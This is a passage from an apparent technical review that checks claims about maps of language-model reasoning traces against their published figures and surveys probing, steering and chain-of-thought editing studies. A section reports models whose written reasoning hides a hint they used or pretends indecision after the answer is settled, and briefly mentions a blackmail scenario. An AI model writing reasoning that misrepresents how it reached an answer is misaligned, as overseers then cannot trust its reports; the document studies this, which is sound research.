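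4. Shuffle the order of the steps within each trace. On a t-SNE map this again leaves the points in place and changes only the lines and the time bins. If a supposed trend survives, it doesn't depend on the order of the reasoning. Most real paths will pass this test easily, however, because neighbouring states share nearly all their text.

5. Compare the path with a random walk of the same length. One way to make such a walk is to take the real moves between states and reverse each one at random, which preserves their sizes. For answer distances, apply this to the logarithms of the perplexities and then normalise, so that the coordinates still add up to 1. If the real moves tend to reverse direction, a walk with a matching pull is a fairer comparison. Project the random walks in the same way as the real path. If they form the same arch, its shape is no evidence of orderly reasoning.

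## What answer-distance maps show about right and wrong traces

Zhou and colleagues draw three main conclusions from their landscapes. Larger models settle on an answer faster, wrong traces settle earlier than right ones, and the intermediate states of a trace often favour a different option from the final one. The paper's appendix has enough numbers to check each conclusion, and some of those numbers support the opposite.

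### What the landscapes look like

Most of the maps show Llama models working on AQuA's five-option algebra problems, with separate panels for right and wrong traces. In the first fifth of the reasoning, the states are widely scattered. Between 20% and 40% of the way through, states from wrong traces are already clustered near wrong options. States from right traces gather near the correct option only in the last fifth.

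Zhou and colleagues also compared four ways of reasoning with Llama-3.1-70B: single chains, tree of thoughts, Monte Carlo tree search, and least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order. Single chains had the highest accuracy, at 84.4%, and their right traces formed a dense group soonest.

The same model scored 80.2% on MMLU, 75.8% on StrategyQA and 64.8% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. The CommonsenseQA map is more concentrated than the others, which the researchers attribute to recall rather than step-by-step reasoning. To support setting CommonsenseQA apart, they score the overlap between pairs of maps, where 1 means identical. But StrategyQA overlaps more with CommonsenseQA (0.889) than with MMLU (0.870), so the scores don't clearly separate CommonsenseQA from the other three. If the score compares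 maps cell by cell, it also depends on how t-SNE happened to rotate each one.

### Larger models and steadier preferences

In the last fifth of the reasoning, the right traces of larger models crowd more densely around the correct option. Zhou and colleagues add that larger models have higher consistency, meaning that the option nearest to an intermediate state is more often the one nearest to the final state. These are their averages, including a test on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

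| Model | Accuracy on AQuA | Consistency on AQuA | Consistency on MMLU | Consistency on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.4% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The 70B model is well ahead on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but consistency doesn't rise steadily among the three smaller models. On AQuA, the smallest model ties with the largest. Without the last step, which always counts as consistent, the scores are roughly 0.44, 0.34, 0.45 and 0.47, so the 1B model still scores higher than the 3B model.

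The table supports the claim that intermediate states often disagree with the final one. On AQuA, about half or more of them do, whatever the model's size.

The map of the 1B model's right traces needs particular caution because many of the 79 traces may be lucky guesses. The model got 15.8% of its answers right, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A trace that ends in a lucky guess need not approach the correct option before the end. The difference between the smallest model's map and the largest one's may therefore be poor evidence of how fast a model settles when it does solve a problem.

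### Four places to be wrong

The claim that wrong traces settle early is hard to reconcile with their low consistency scores. A trace that settles on its final option 40% of the way through and stays there must have a consistency of at least 0.6. The averages on AQuA are only 0.40 to 0.51, and Zhou and colleagues report that wrong traces score significantly lower than right ones, so a typical wrong trace must still be changing its preference after the 40% mark. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that wrong traces "remain highly consistent around a wrong option", which contradicts their own observation that wrong traces are less consistent.

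The layout of the map may explain this. An AQuA question has four wrong options and one correct one, so if a state's nearest option were random, it would be a wrong one 80% of the time. Suppose a wrong trace is nearest to C 30% of the way through, D at 60% and E at the end. All three options are wrong, so the trace appears to have settled by 30%, although its nearest option changed twice. A right trace appears settled only when it stays near the one correct option, and any state near another option looks like exploration.

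This can't be the whole explanation, because wrong traces also settled somewhat earlier on StrongReject, which has only two options. But it could account for much of the pattern on AQuA. A researcher could check by recording where the nearest option last changes in each trace, then comparing right and wrong traces of the same question.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) defines early commitment in this stricter way for multiple-choice questions about images. It takes only the questions that the model got wrong and scores the options before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. On average, the correct option leads slightly at the start, by 0.285 to 0.268, but the wrong option that the model eventually chooses has overtaken it by the 25% mark and stays ahead. This is better evidence that errors can begin early, but it doesn't show that wrong traces settle sooner than right ones, because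 the analysis leaves out right answers. Individual traces could also switch back and forth even though the averages stay in the same order.

Zhou and colleagues found that only nine of 500 traces from the 8B model came close to the correct answer and then ended wrong. At the model's reported accuracy, about 234 of the 500 would be wrong, so few wrong traces seem to come close to the correct answer first. The other wrong traces could still have switched between wrong options.

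Higher consistency doesn't always indicate a right answer either. In the control with random thoughts described earlier, the incorrect chains were more consistent than the correct ones at every length. On StrategyQA, right traces become more consistent than wrong ones only after about 60% of the reasoning.

### A coefficient above one

To measure settling without relying on the map, Zhou and colleagues fit a line to the logarithm of a state's distance *d*<sub>*i*</sub> from its destination:

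$$\ln d_i \approx \alpha + \beta i$$

Here *i* is the number of the step. The convergence coefficient is *e*<sup>*β*</sup>, the factor by which the distance changes at each step. A value below 1 means that the trace is approaching its destination, and a value above 1 means that it is moving away. The paper gives these values for four ways of reasoning, along with a measure called speed:

| Method | Coefficient, right traces | Coefficient, wrong traces | Speed | Accuracy |
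|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 1.026 | 0.975 | 0.322 | 84.4% |
| Least-to-most | 1.026 | 0.989 | 0.224 | 82.2% |
| Tree of thoughts | 1.004 | 0.987 | 0.205 | 81.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.002 | 0.985 | 0.198 | 75.8% |

The 70B model's single chains average between 13 and 14 steps. Over 13 steps, a coefficient of 1.026 increases the distance by about 40%, while 0.975 reduces it by 28%. By this measure, right traces drift away from the answer rather than settling late.

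Late settling would give a different coefficient. For example, a trace that stays 0.2 from its destination for eight steps, then spends its last two steps at a distance of 0.05, has a coefficient of 0.87, which indicates faster convergence than any value in the table. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that right traces show "slight divergence", but they still count the result as support for the pattern in the maps.

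The coefficient's meaning depends on the destination, and the paper describes that destination in three ways. In one passage, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distance to the final answer, and by that definition right traces move away from the answer they eventually give. In another, it is the distance to the trace's own last state. That distance is zero at the last step, and zero has no logarithm, so the fit has to leave this step out. A right trace could then drift away and jump back at the end, which would be compatible with late settling.

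The remaining definition is the distance to the correct option. If the table uses it, right traces move away from the correct option and wrong traces move towards it, the reverse of what the maps are supposed to show.

The coordinates might also push the coefficient above 1. If the distance is measured to an option's landmark, a state with no preference among five options is 0.2 away. As certainty in the correct answer grows, the state should move closer to that answer's landmark, but a single very unlikely option can leave it as much as 0.87 away. In that case, a coefficient above 1 would reflect growing certainty.

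All four methods show a lower coefficient for wrong traces, so there may be a real difference between right and wrong traces. Zhou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 without describing the test. A paired t-test on the four rows gives about 0.035, but the rows aren't fully independent because every method used the same dataset.

### A speed taken from the plot

Speed is the same ratio as the directness of a path through hidden states, but calculated from positions on the flat map. Despite its name, it doesn't show how soon a trace reaches its answer. A trace that stays in one place for nine steps and jumps to its answer on the tenth has the maximum speed of 1.

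The distortions of t-SNE also affect speed. Zhou and colleagues write that none of their results relies on the geometry of the flat map, but in the same discussion they cite speed as evidence. They could avoid the problem by calculating the same ratio from the original answer distances.

The paper reports that speed and accuracy are strongly correlated, with a p-value of 9.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. The four rows in the published table have a correlation of 0.72, which with only four points gives a p-value of 0.28. The methods rank in the same order on both measures, but that would happen by chance one time in 24. The reported p-value must come from more data than the table contains, and the paper doesn't say what data or which test. If the test treats each trace as a separate observation, it ignores the similarity between traces for the same question.

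Differences in trace length might explain the ranking. The speed of a random walk is roughly 1/√*N* after *N* moves, so walks of about 10, 20, 24 and 26 moves would produce the four speeds in the table. Even if every method moved in the same way, tree searches with longer traces than the single chains would have lower speeds.

The two measures also rank the methods differently by how fast they settle. Single chains have the highest speed, but their right traces tie for the highest convergence coefficient, which means the slowest approach. Monte Carlo tree search has the lowest speed and the lowest coefficient for right traces. Whether more accurate methods settle faster therefore depends on the measure.

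### How the researchers reply

Within one model, the traces that settle early are more often wrong, even though larger, stronger models take a more direct route on average. Zhou and colleagues see no contradiction, because the first finding compares traces from the same model and the second compares different models. They liken this to a strong problem-solver who is usually quick, but whose quickest answers are often overconfident mistakes.

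The reply is logically sound, since both patterns can hold at once. Supporting it, though, requires numbers for each model size. According to the text, larger models have higher speeds and lower coefficients, but the published table covers only the four methods.

Zhou and colleagues also drew landscapes for Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Wrong traces again moved towards wrong options in the early and middle stages. The same happened with reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with two further methods of structuring the reasoning, and in the label-swapping test described earlier. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to the Llama family. But all these maps place states by the same rule, so each map of a five-option question has four wrong landmarks and one correct one.

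In one check, Zhou and colleagues redrew the 8B model's map using only questions it answered correctly less than 50%, 40% or 30% of the time. On these harder questions, the wrong traces were more spread out in the last two fifths, and the researchers describe the model as less decisive. The model therefore seems to commit less firmly to wrong answers on the questions it most often gets wrong.

### Voting with a random forest

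In a more practical test, Zhou and colleagues examined whether answer distances can help choose between traces. They trained a verifier, a program that estimates whether a trace is right, on 20 questions from each dataset's training set. The verifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Its inputs are the answer distances and consistency of each state, not the text.

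In an ordinary majority vote, every trace counts equally. Here, the verifier's score *g*<sub>*i*</sub> becomes the weight of trace *i*, and the answer with the largest total wins:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{q} g_i \cdot \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = c)$$

The indicator is 1 if trace *i* gives answer *c* and 0 otherwise. With ten single chains per question on AQuA, the results were:

| Model | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote |
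|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72% | 73% |

The average gain across all four methods and all four models was about 2 percentage points, or one question out of 50. Accuracy never fell, which is encouraging, but the 16 comparisons use the same dataset, so they aren't 16 separate confirmations. A variant that judged each state separately made no difference in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

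The scoring is also unclear. A single run on 50 questions can only score even percentages, so 51% and 73% must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of questions. The 70B model's ordinary vote scored 72%, although 84.4% of its single traces were right and voting usually raises accuracy. For both figures to come from the same 500 traces, the model would have to be right on nearly every trace for 36 questions, and on more than four traces in ten for the other 14 while still losing each vote. The two figures more likely come from different runs or scoring rules.

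Zhou and colleagues also tested verifiers on datasets they had not been trained on. Accuracy rose in four of the 12 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight. No verifier raised accuracy on MMLU, not even the one trained on it.

### From 32% to 68% on yes-or-no questions

The verifier's largest gain comes from giving it more traces to choose from. These are its scores with Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, using consistency alone, the features that the paper calls "2D information" alone, or both:

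| Traces per question | Consistency | 2D information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| 20 | 32% | 30% | 46% |
| 30 | 32% | 36% | 56% |
| 40 | 32% | 34% | 68% |
| 50 | 32% | 30% | 66% |

Zhou and colleagues take the rise as evidence that their features capture important information about reasoning. But StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. On 50 questions, guessing would score 32% or lower less than 1% of the time. Something systematic must be pushing the model's score below chance, and the paper doesn't identify it.

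The best score is exactly 100% minus the starting score, which is what reversing every answer would produce. If the ordinary vote is wrong on 68% of yes-or-no questions, the opposite answer is right on 68%. A weighted vote can reverse the majority. If 30 traces answer "yes" with a weight of 0.2 each and 10 answer "no" with a weight of 0.7 each, "no" wins by 7 to 6. The verifier may therefore have learned to correct a consistent bias towards one answer, which would require no information about the quality of the reasoning.

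The program that reads the answers could also be at fault, because it might count a small model's response as wrong when it doesn't end with a clear yes or no. If 36% of the answers were unreadable and half of the rest were right, accuracy would be 32%. A verifier could then improve the score just by giving unreadable answers less weight.

The 70B model scores 75.8% on StrategyQA, which makes a general error in the answer key less likely. However, its map for this dataset is also odd, because the states gather near an option other than the trace's final answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to unstable reasoning and note that other models and methods don't show it. The same pattern could appear if the options are worded differently from the way the model states its answer.

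None of these explanations is established. The share of unreadable answers, the number of yes and no answers, and the score of a reversed vote would show which is right.

The order of the coordinates also needs checking. The researchers tested the verifier on the same data that the maps use, and if they kept the maps' order, with the correct answer first, the verifier's input showed which answer was correct. Its small gains on AQuA suggest that it made little use of this information, but ruling out a leak would require checking the code.

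### Early and late signs of failure

The early settling in these maps seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that the hidden states of right and wrong traces look much alike in the first steps and separate near the end. Both findings could be true, because the two methods use different information.

Drawing the map requires knowing the correct answer, but a classifier has to judge a new trace without knowing it. Suppose a model settles on option C early in every trace. Whether the map shows early success or early failure depends on whether C is correct, but the hidden states may look the same either way. A model can therefore commit to a wrong answer early without any sign at that point that it is wrong.

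The tasks also differ. AQuA's options are part of the question, so the model can favour one before it has calculated anything. The GSM8K problems in the hidden-state study have no options, and a wrong total may not exist until the model makes a mistake. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested when the answer to such problems becomes available by giving Qwen 2.5 models longer and longer parts of a correct solution and asking for the answer each time. When the models had only the early steps, their accuracy was about 5% of its level with the full solution.

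"Early" also means different things in the two studies. In the 70B model's average trace on AQuA, 20% to 40% of the way through is about steps 3 to 5. The solutions in the hidden-state study had a median of four steps, so the move from step 1 to step 2 already reaches the halfway point. That study's "late" signal includes the state just before the answer marker, when the text usually contains the result.

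Other studies do find early signs of correctness in hidden states. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can predict correctness from very short openings. Predictions seem to get worse later in the reasoning, but the paper attributes this mainly to selection, since traces still running tend to come from harder questions.

Difficulty may explain much of the early signal as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states add little to predictions of correctness across questions once those predictions account for difficulty. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

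Studies of confidence also differ on when right and wrong traces are easiest to tell apart. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) makes the model answer at each step and records the probability of the answer's tokens. Right traces reach high confidence early, while confidence in wrong answers rises later, so the two groups are easier to separate near the start. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead follows confidence along the text of the trace and finds the clearest separation near the end. The difference may come from what each study measures. Once the model has written an answer, right or wrong, it can repeat that answer confidently when forced to respond, while its confidence in the text leading up to the answer may still vary.

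Resampling gives less support to the idea that models lock in wrong answers early. Du and colleagues found that wrong responses rarely had a high chance of reaching their final answer from the start. When Qwen3-1.7B ran without its thinking mode, the step in wrong responses that most often changed the outcome was the one stating the final answer. In those cases, the model seems to have produced the wrong answer at the end.

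The text itself can contain early signs that a trace may be going wrong. *AbductionBench* (2026) covers tasks in which a model looks for the best explanation of some evidence. Across eight models, wrong traces contained more unresolved contradictions than right ones from the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. Around the midpoint, they also contained more backtracking and expressions of doubt.

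In conversations, Liang and colleagues found something closer to early settling. They measured how widely the hidden states had spread up to each turn, then fitted a line to the spread over time. It grew less, or shrank more, in failed conversations than in successful ones for all six combinations of task and model, though the difference was not statistically significant for either model on the airline task. Hidden states that stay close together might mean that the model has settled on a bad plan, but they might also mean that the conversation keeps returning to the same points.

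Recording answer distances and hidden states for the same traces would test whether the two kinds of evidence are consistent. Each multiple-choice question should have both right and wrong traces, and the measurements should stop before the model first states its answer. If the answer option nearest to a wrong trace becomes fixed well before a classifier can tell that trace from a right one using hidden states, the model is settling on an answer before there is a detectable sign of error. If the nearest option keeps changing until the end, the early clusters on the map probably come from having more wrong options than right ones.

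## Testing whether a map follows the model's computation

A map can represent its data accurately and still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. A tree drawn from the text leaves out any influence the model didn't write down. A hidden-state map may show information that the model holds but doesn't use. Answer distances come from the model's own probabilities, but they measure what it would answer if its reasoning were cut short.

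### What the model leaves out of the text

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models can justify biased answers with convincing but misleading chains of thought. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought or cut them short, then used the loss of accuracy to estimate how much the models relied on those chains. In some cases, larger models ignored their own reasoning. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to benchmark questions and checked whether the model's written reasoning revealed that it had used them. The reasoning did so in less than 20% of samples, according to the summary in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

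Suppose the question about Mia's pens adds that a professor thinks the answer is 33, and the model answers 33 without mentioning the professor. A tree of its steps would show a mistaken addition and nothing about the hint. An answer-distance map would do slightly better, because the hint is part of the question and can affect every score. The trajectory may begin close to 33, but the map wouldn't show why.

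A researcher could score the same steps again with the hint deleted from the question. If the states move away from 33, the hint was affecting the scores directly. If they don't move, any influence the hint had must already be in the steps.

### Decoding the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer is already present before it writes any reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each question, they saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They then let the model reason and answer, and calculated

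$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>yes</sub> is the average hidden state for the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and *μ*<sub>no</sub> is the average for the rest. The score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and *w*. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 test questions per task:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC for predicting the model's answer |
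|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Is the statement about sport plausible? | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |

On anachronisms, the probe must be following the model's own answer, not just the correct one. The model got 13% of these questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.87. Across all five models, the AUC was lowest on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where reasoning generally helped most.

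In the first row of the table, however, reasoning raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, or 59 questions out of 500, which it shouldn't have done if the model had already settled its answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt for direct answers used the same worked examples with their reasoning removed. Still, it suggests that a hidden state can predict the answer a model will reach by reasoning even when the model wouldn't give that answer straight away. For example, the state may determine which facts the model will recall, and those facts may then determine the answer.

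In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer from its hidden states, from the answer it gave when forced to answer at that point, and from the text alone. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the text-only predictions, with the option of responding that the trace didn't yet indicate an answer.

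On MMLU, the hidden-state probe and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods began near chance and generally improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if it were undecided although it is already confident. They measure this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

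The measure depends only on the slopes, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 50 points ahead of the reader throughout. The accuracy curves are better evidence, and they show the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

One MMLU question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's probability for B did not change. A tree of this trace would show three rounds of comparison that apparently made no difference.

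In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. Such steps are therefore more common when the model is unsure, but Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between the timing of these steps and shifts in the probe's prediction. So a branch at the word "Wait" on a map doesn't show that the model's preferred answer changed there.

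The study also found that linear probes that used a single token performed near chance, and only probes that combined the states of many tokens worked. A hidden-state map that takes one token per step could therefore miss the answer even if the model's hidden states contain it.

### When forced and free answers differ

Suppose a trace has just produced a number that matches option B. The model chooses B 90% of the time if it has to answer immediately, but only 55% of the time if it continues freely. Both figures can be right. Perhaps the model goes straight to its answer in half of its continuations and chooses B in 90% of those. In the other half, it checks its work, usually finds a mistake, and chooses B only 20% of the time, which brings the average to 55%.

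In general, the probability of reaching answer *a* from state *s* is

$$P_{\text{free}}(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(z \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, z)$$

where each *z* is a possible continuation up to the answer. Forcing an answer replaces all these continuations with one that the researcher has chosen. A map built from forced answers would place this state very close to B, although 45% of continuations end elsewhere. A difference this large is cheap to detect. With only 20 continuations, the standard error of the 55% is about 11 percentage points, and the gap is 35.

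The prompt used to force an answer can also affect the result. In the smaller models that Boppana and colleagues tested, the probe became more accurate during the reasoning while forced answers barely improved. They suggest that the forcing prompt may be partly responsible, because the model wouldn't have written it at that point. Zhou and colleagues use no such prompt and score each option directly after the last step. The model would normally start another sentence there, so their coordinates may come from comparing continuations that are all very unlikely.

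Measurements of this kind can also make reasoning look more useful than it is. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts each trace at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and measures the probability of the model's eventual answer at each. The probability rose along the trace in nearly all the models, which the paper takes as evidence that they use their chains of thought.

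This counts against the idea that models settle every answer before the first step, but an average can combine questions settled at the start with questions settled later. If the answer is certain from the start on 60% of questions and its probability rises from 20% to 100% on the others, the average rises from 68% to 100%. The last part of a trace also tends to state the result, so a model that only copied it would show a rise too.

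### What Zhou and colleagues claim for their maps

Zhou and colleagues say that a landscape shows how the model's belief over the listed answers changes. They don't claim to reconstruct a hidden "conceptual reasoning structure". They justify this by arguing that a language model acts through its probabilities, so any hidden process must eventually appear in them.

That is true of the probabilities of the text the model goes on to write, but it needn't be true of the scores of four options at a point where the model isn't about to answer. In the invented case, the model's tendency to check its work affects the free continuations, but the forced figure of 90% doesn't reflect it.

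One untested proposal for detecting reasoning written after the model has already decided uses example thresholds of over 80% confidence in one answer early on and over 60% consistency across the trace. This rule would detect early confidence, but a confident model may still check its answer properly and keep it because the check succeeds. This could happen in most traces on easy questions.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that could help test the rule. The model's training prompts gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it, so the answer always came before the reasoning. An ordinary comparison model was trained on the same reasoning text. A good detector should flag this model's traces but not the comparison model's. This model would be easier to detect than real cases, because a model with the answer in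 its prompt can copy it when the researcher scores the options.

### Four tests, from weaker to stronger

Suppose a map seems to show that step 4 of a trace moved the model towards option B. Researchers can test this reading in several ways:

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use positions on the map to predict the outcomes of new traces | The pattern is a coincidence in the traces used to draw the map | The positions may reflect something else that predicts the outcome, such as the difficulty of the question |
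| Compare the map with free continuations before and after step 4 | The pattern appears only because the researcher forced an answer | The model might have reached B without this particular step |
| Remove or replace step 4 and let the model continue | The answer doesn't depend on the text of step 4 | The model may use the text in a different way from the one the map suggests |
| Change the hidden states that the map displays | The model holds the displayed information but doesn't use it | The change may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself |

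A prediction test should use new questions as well as new traces, because otherwise the map's success may come from matching traces to questions already used to build it. Both sets of probes described above pass this test. The probes from Boppana and colleagues were trained on MMLU and also worked on GPQA-Diamond. But a map that passes this test can still fail the next one, since a map of forced answers can predict outcomes fairly well and still differ from free continuations at many individual states.

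Editing a chain of thought can test whether a model needs the text to reach its answer, and whether the text can change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a chain with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model.

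The models mostly didn't need the text to reach their answers, but they often followed misleading text. So if replacing a step changes the answer, this shows that text at that point can influence the model. To find out whether the original step mattered, the researcher has to remove it and see what the model does.

A replacement that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced at that point. The two kinds of sentence changed the model's immediate plan about equally often (65% and 67% of cases).

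To test whether the models use the direction *w*, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*. The direction *w* changed more answers than the random vectors in every combination of model and task. When large, the random vectors also changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options.

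Steering often changed the reasoning along with the answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the new answer. In others, it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues take these mismatches as evidence that the answer doesn't always depend on the written reasoning.

However, they also steered the answer tokens, which they acknowledge may have influenced the answer directly. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Another check would be to give the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy gives the new answer, the reasoning text is enough to produce the effect.

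The one reasoning model they tested gave a weaker result. They could decode its answer to some extent before it reasoned, but steering rarely changed that answer. The evidence that models use an answer formed in advance therefore comes mainly from small models that weren't trained to reason at length.

### Tracing and swapping unspoken concepts

Attribution graphs give some information about what happens inside the model, which even a successful edit to the text doesn't. To make one, researchers break the model's internal activity into learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Cox and colleagues mention a graph from 2025 in which the model took its answer directly from the prompt rather than from its written reasoning. This shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are,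 because each graph covers only one computation on one prompt.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a cheaper way to read hidden states. It estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

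Here *h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub> is the hidden state at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,*t′*</sub> is the final-layer state at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier state would change the final one, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>, then converting the result to token scores as the model usually does with final states, gives a ranked list of words.

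For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the hidden states with the "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

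The spider component might already have contained the answer 8, so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs.

A model can also carry out several steps before it writes anything. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 had 21, 42 and 49 at the top of the list in successively later layers. A map with one point per written step would show this calculation as a single point.

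Another experiment separates information that a model holds from information that it uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the word lists about equally often in all four. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

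The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage. Even so, the part of the hidden state that the researchers could read had a clear effect on some tasks and almost none on others. A map that grouped these hidden states by language would look equally convincing for all four tasks.

The same study gives some support to maps of written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word components at each token, performance on GSM8K fell much less if the model wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They suggest that the model used the written steps to store intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in its hidden states, which would make those steps part of its computation.

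The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. The swap tests used short prompts with brief answers, so they don't show how well the method would explain a decision that develops over hundreds of written steps.

Failed swaps are especially hard to interpret. In a separate test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present in the hidden states. The model may not have been using the concept, or may have represented it in a form that the method couldn't detect.

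## Using a map to locate an error

A map that captures only part of the model's computation can still help someone find a mistake, because it points to a step whose text the reader can check. In one failure that Zhou and colleagues quote in part, the reader can use the map to find the text that shows what went wrong.

### The right percentage and the wrong letter

This is the trace from earlier sections in which Llama-3.1-8B works out 28% and then answers C. In the question, a shop sold an appliance for 20% less than its original retail price, which was 60% above the wholesale cost. How far above the wholesale cost was the selling price: (A) 20%, (B) 28%, (C) 36%, (D) 40% or (E) 42%?

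If the wholesale cost is 100, the retail price is 160 and the selling price is 0.8 × 160 = 128, so the answer is B. The model gives this figure at steps 11 and 12, then picks C at step 13.

The model's preference for the correct option, 28%, almost disappears in the last two steps. The distance to that option is 0.077 at step 11 and 0.182 at the end. Since the five distances add up to 1, the other four options average 0.231 at step 11, three times as far away as the correct one, and 0.205 at the end, only 1.12 times as far.

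That change is a good reason to open the trace at step 11, but it doesn't explain the failure. The same two distances could appear if the model had reached 28% and then rejected it after a faulty check, or if it had confused the wholesale and retail prices near the end. The text rules out both explanations, because the calculation and the sentence stating the result are correct, and the model then gives the wrong letter.

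Zhou and colleagues describe the trace as drifting away from the correct path, which suggests that the argument gradually went wrong, but nothing in the printed steps supports that. The paper also gives distances only for steps 11 and 13, so a reader can't tell whether the change began at step 12, or whether C was the nearest option at the end.

A short program would find this mistake better than a map would. It could take the last percentage in the trace, look up its letter and compare that with the letter the model chose. A map is more useful for mistakes nobody has thought to write a rule for.

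### Nine traces out of 500

Zhou and colleagues found that only nine of 500 traces came close to the correct answer and then ended on a wrong one. These make up about 4% of the model's wrong traces. All nine came from four of the 50 questions, so they are closer to four independent cases than to nine.

The count depends on what "close" means, and the paper gives no cut-off. It also quotes from only one of the nine traces. If the other eight contain the same kind of slip with the letter, the group reflects how the model reports its answers more than how it reasons.

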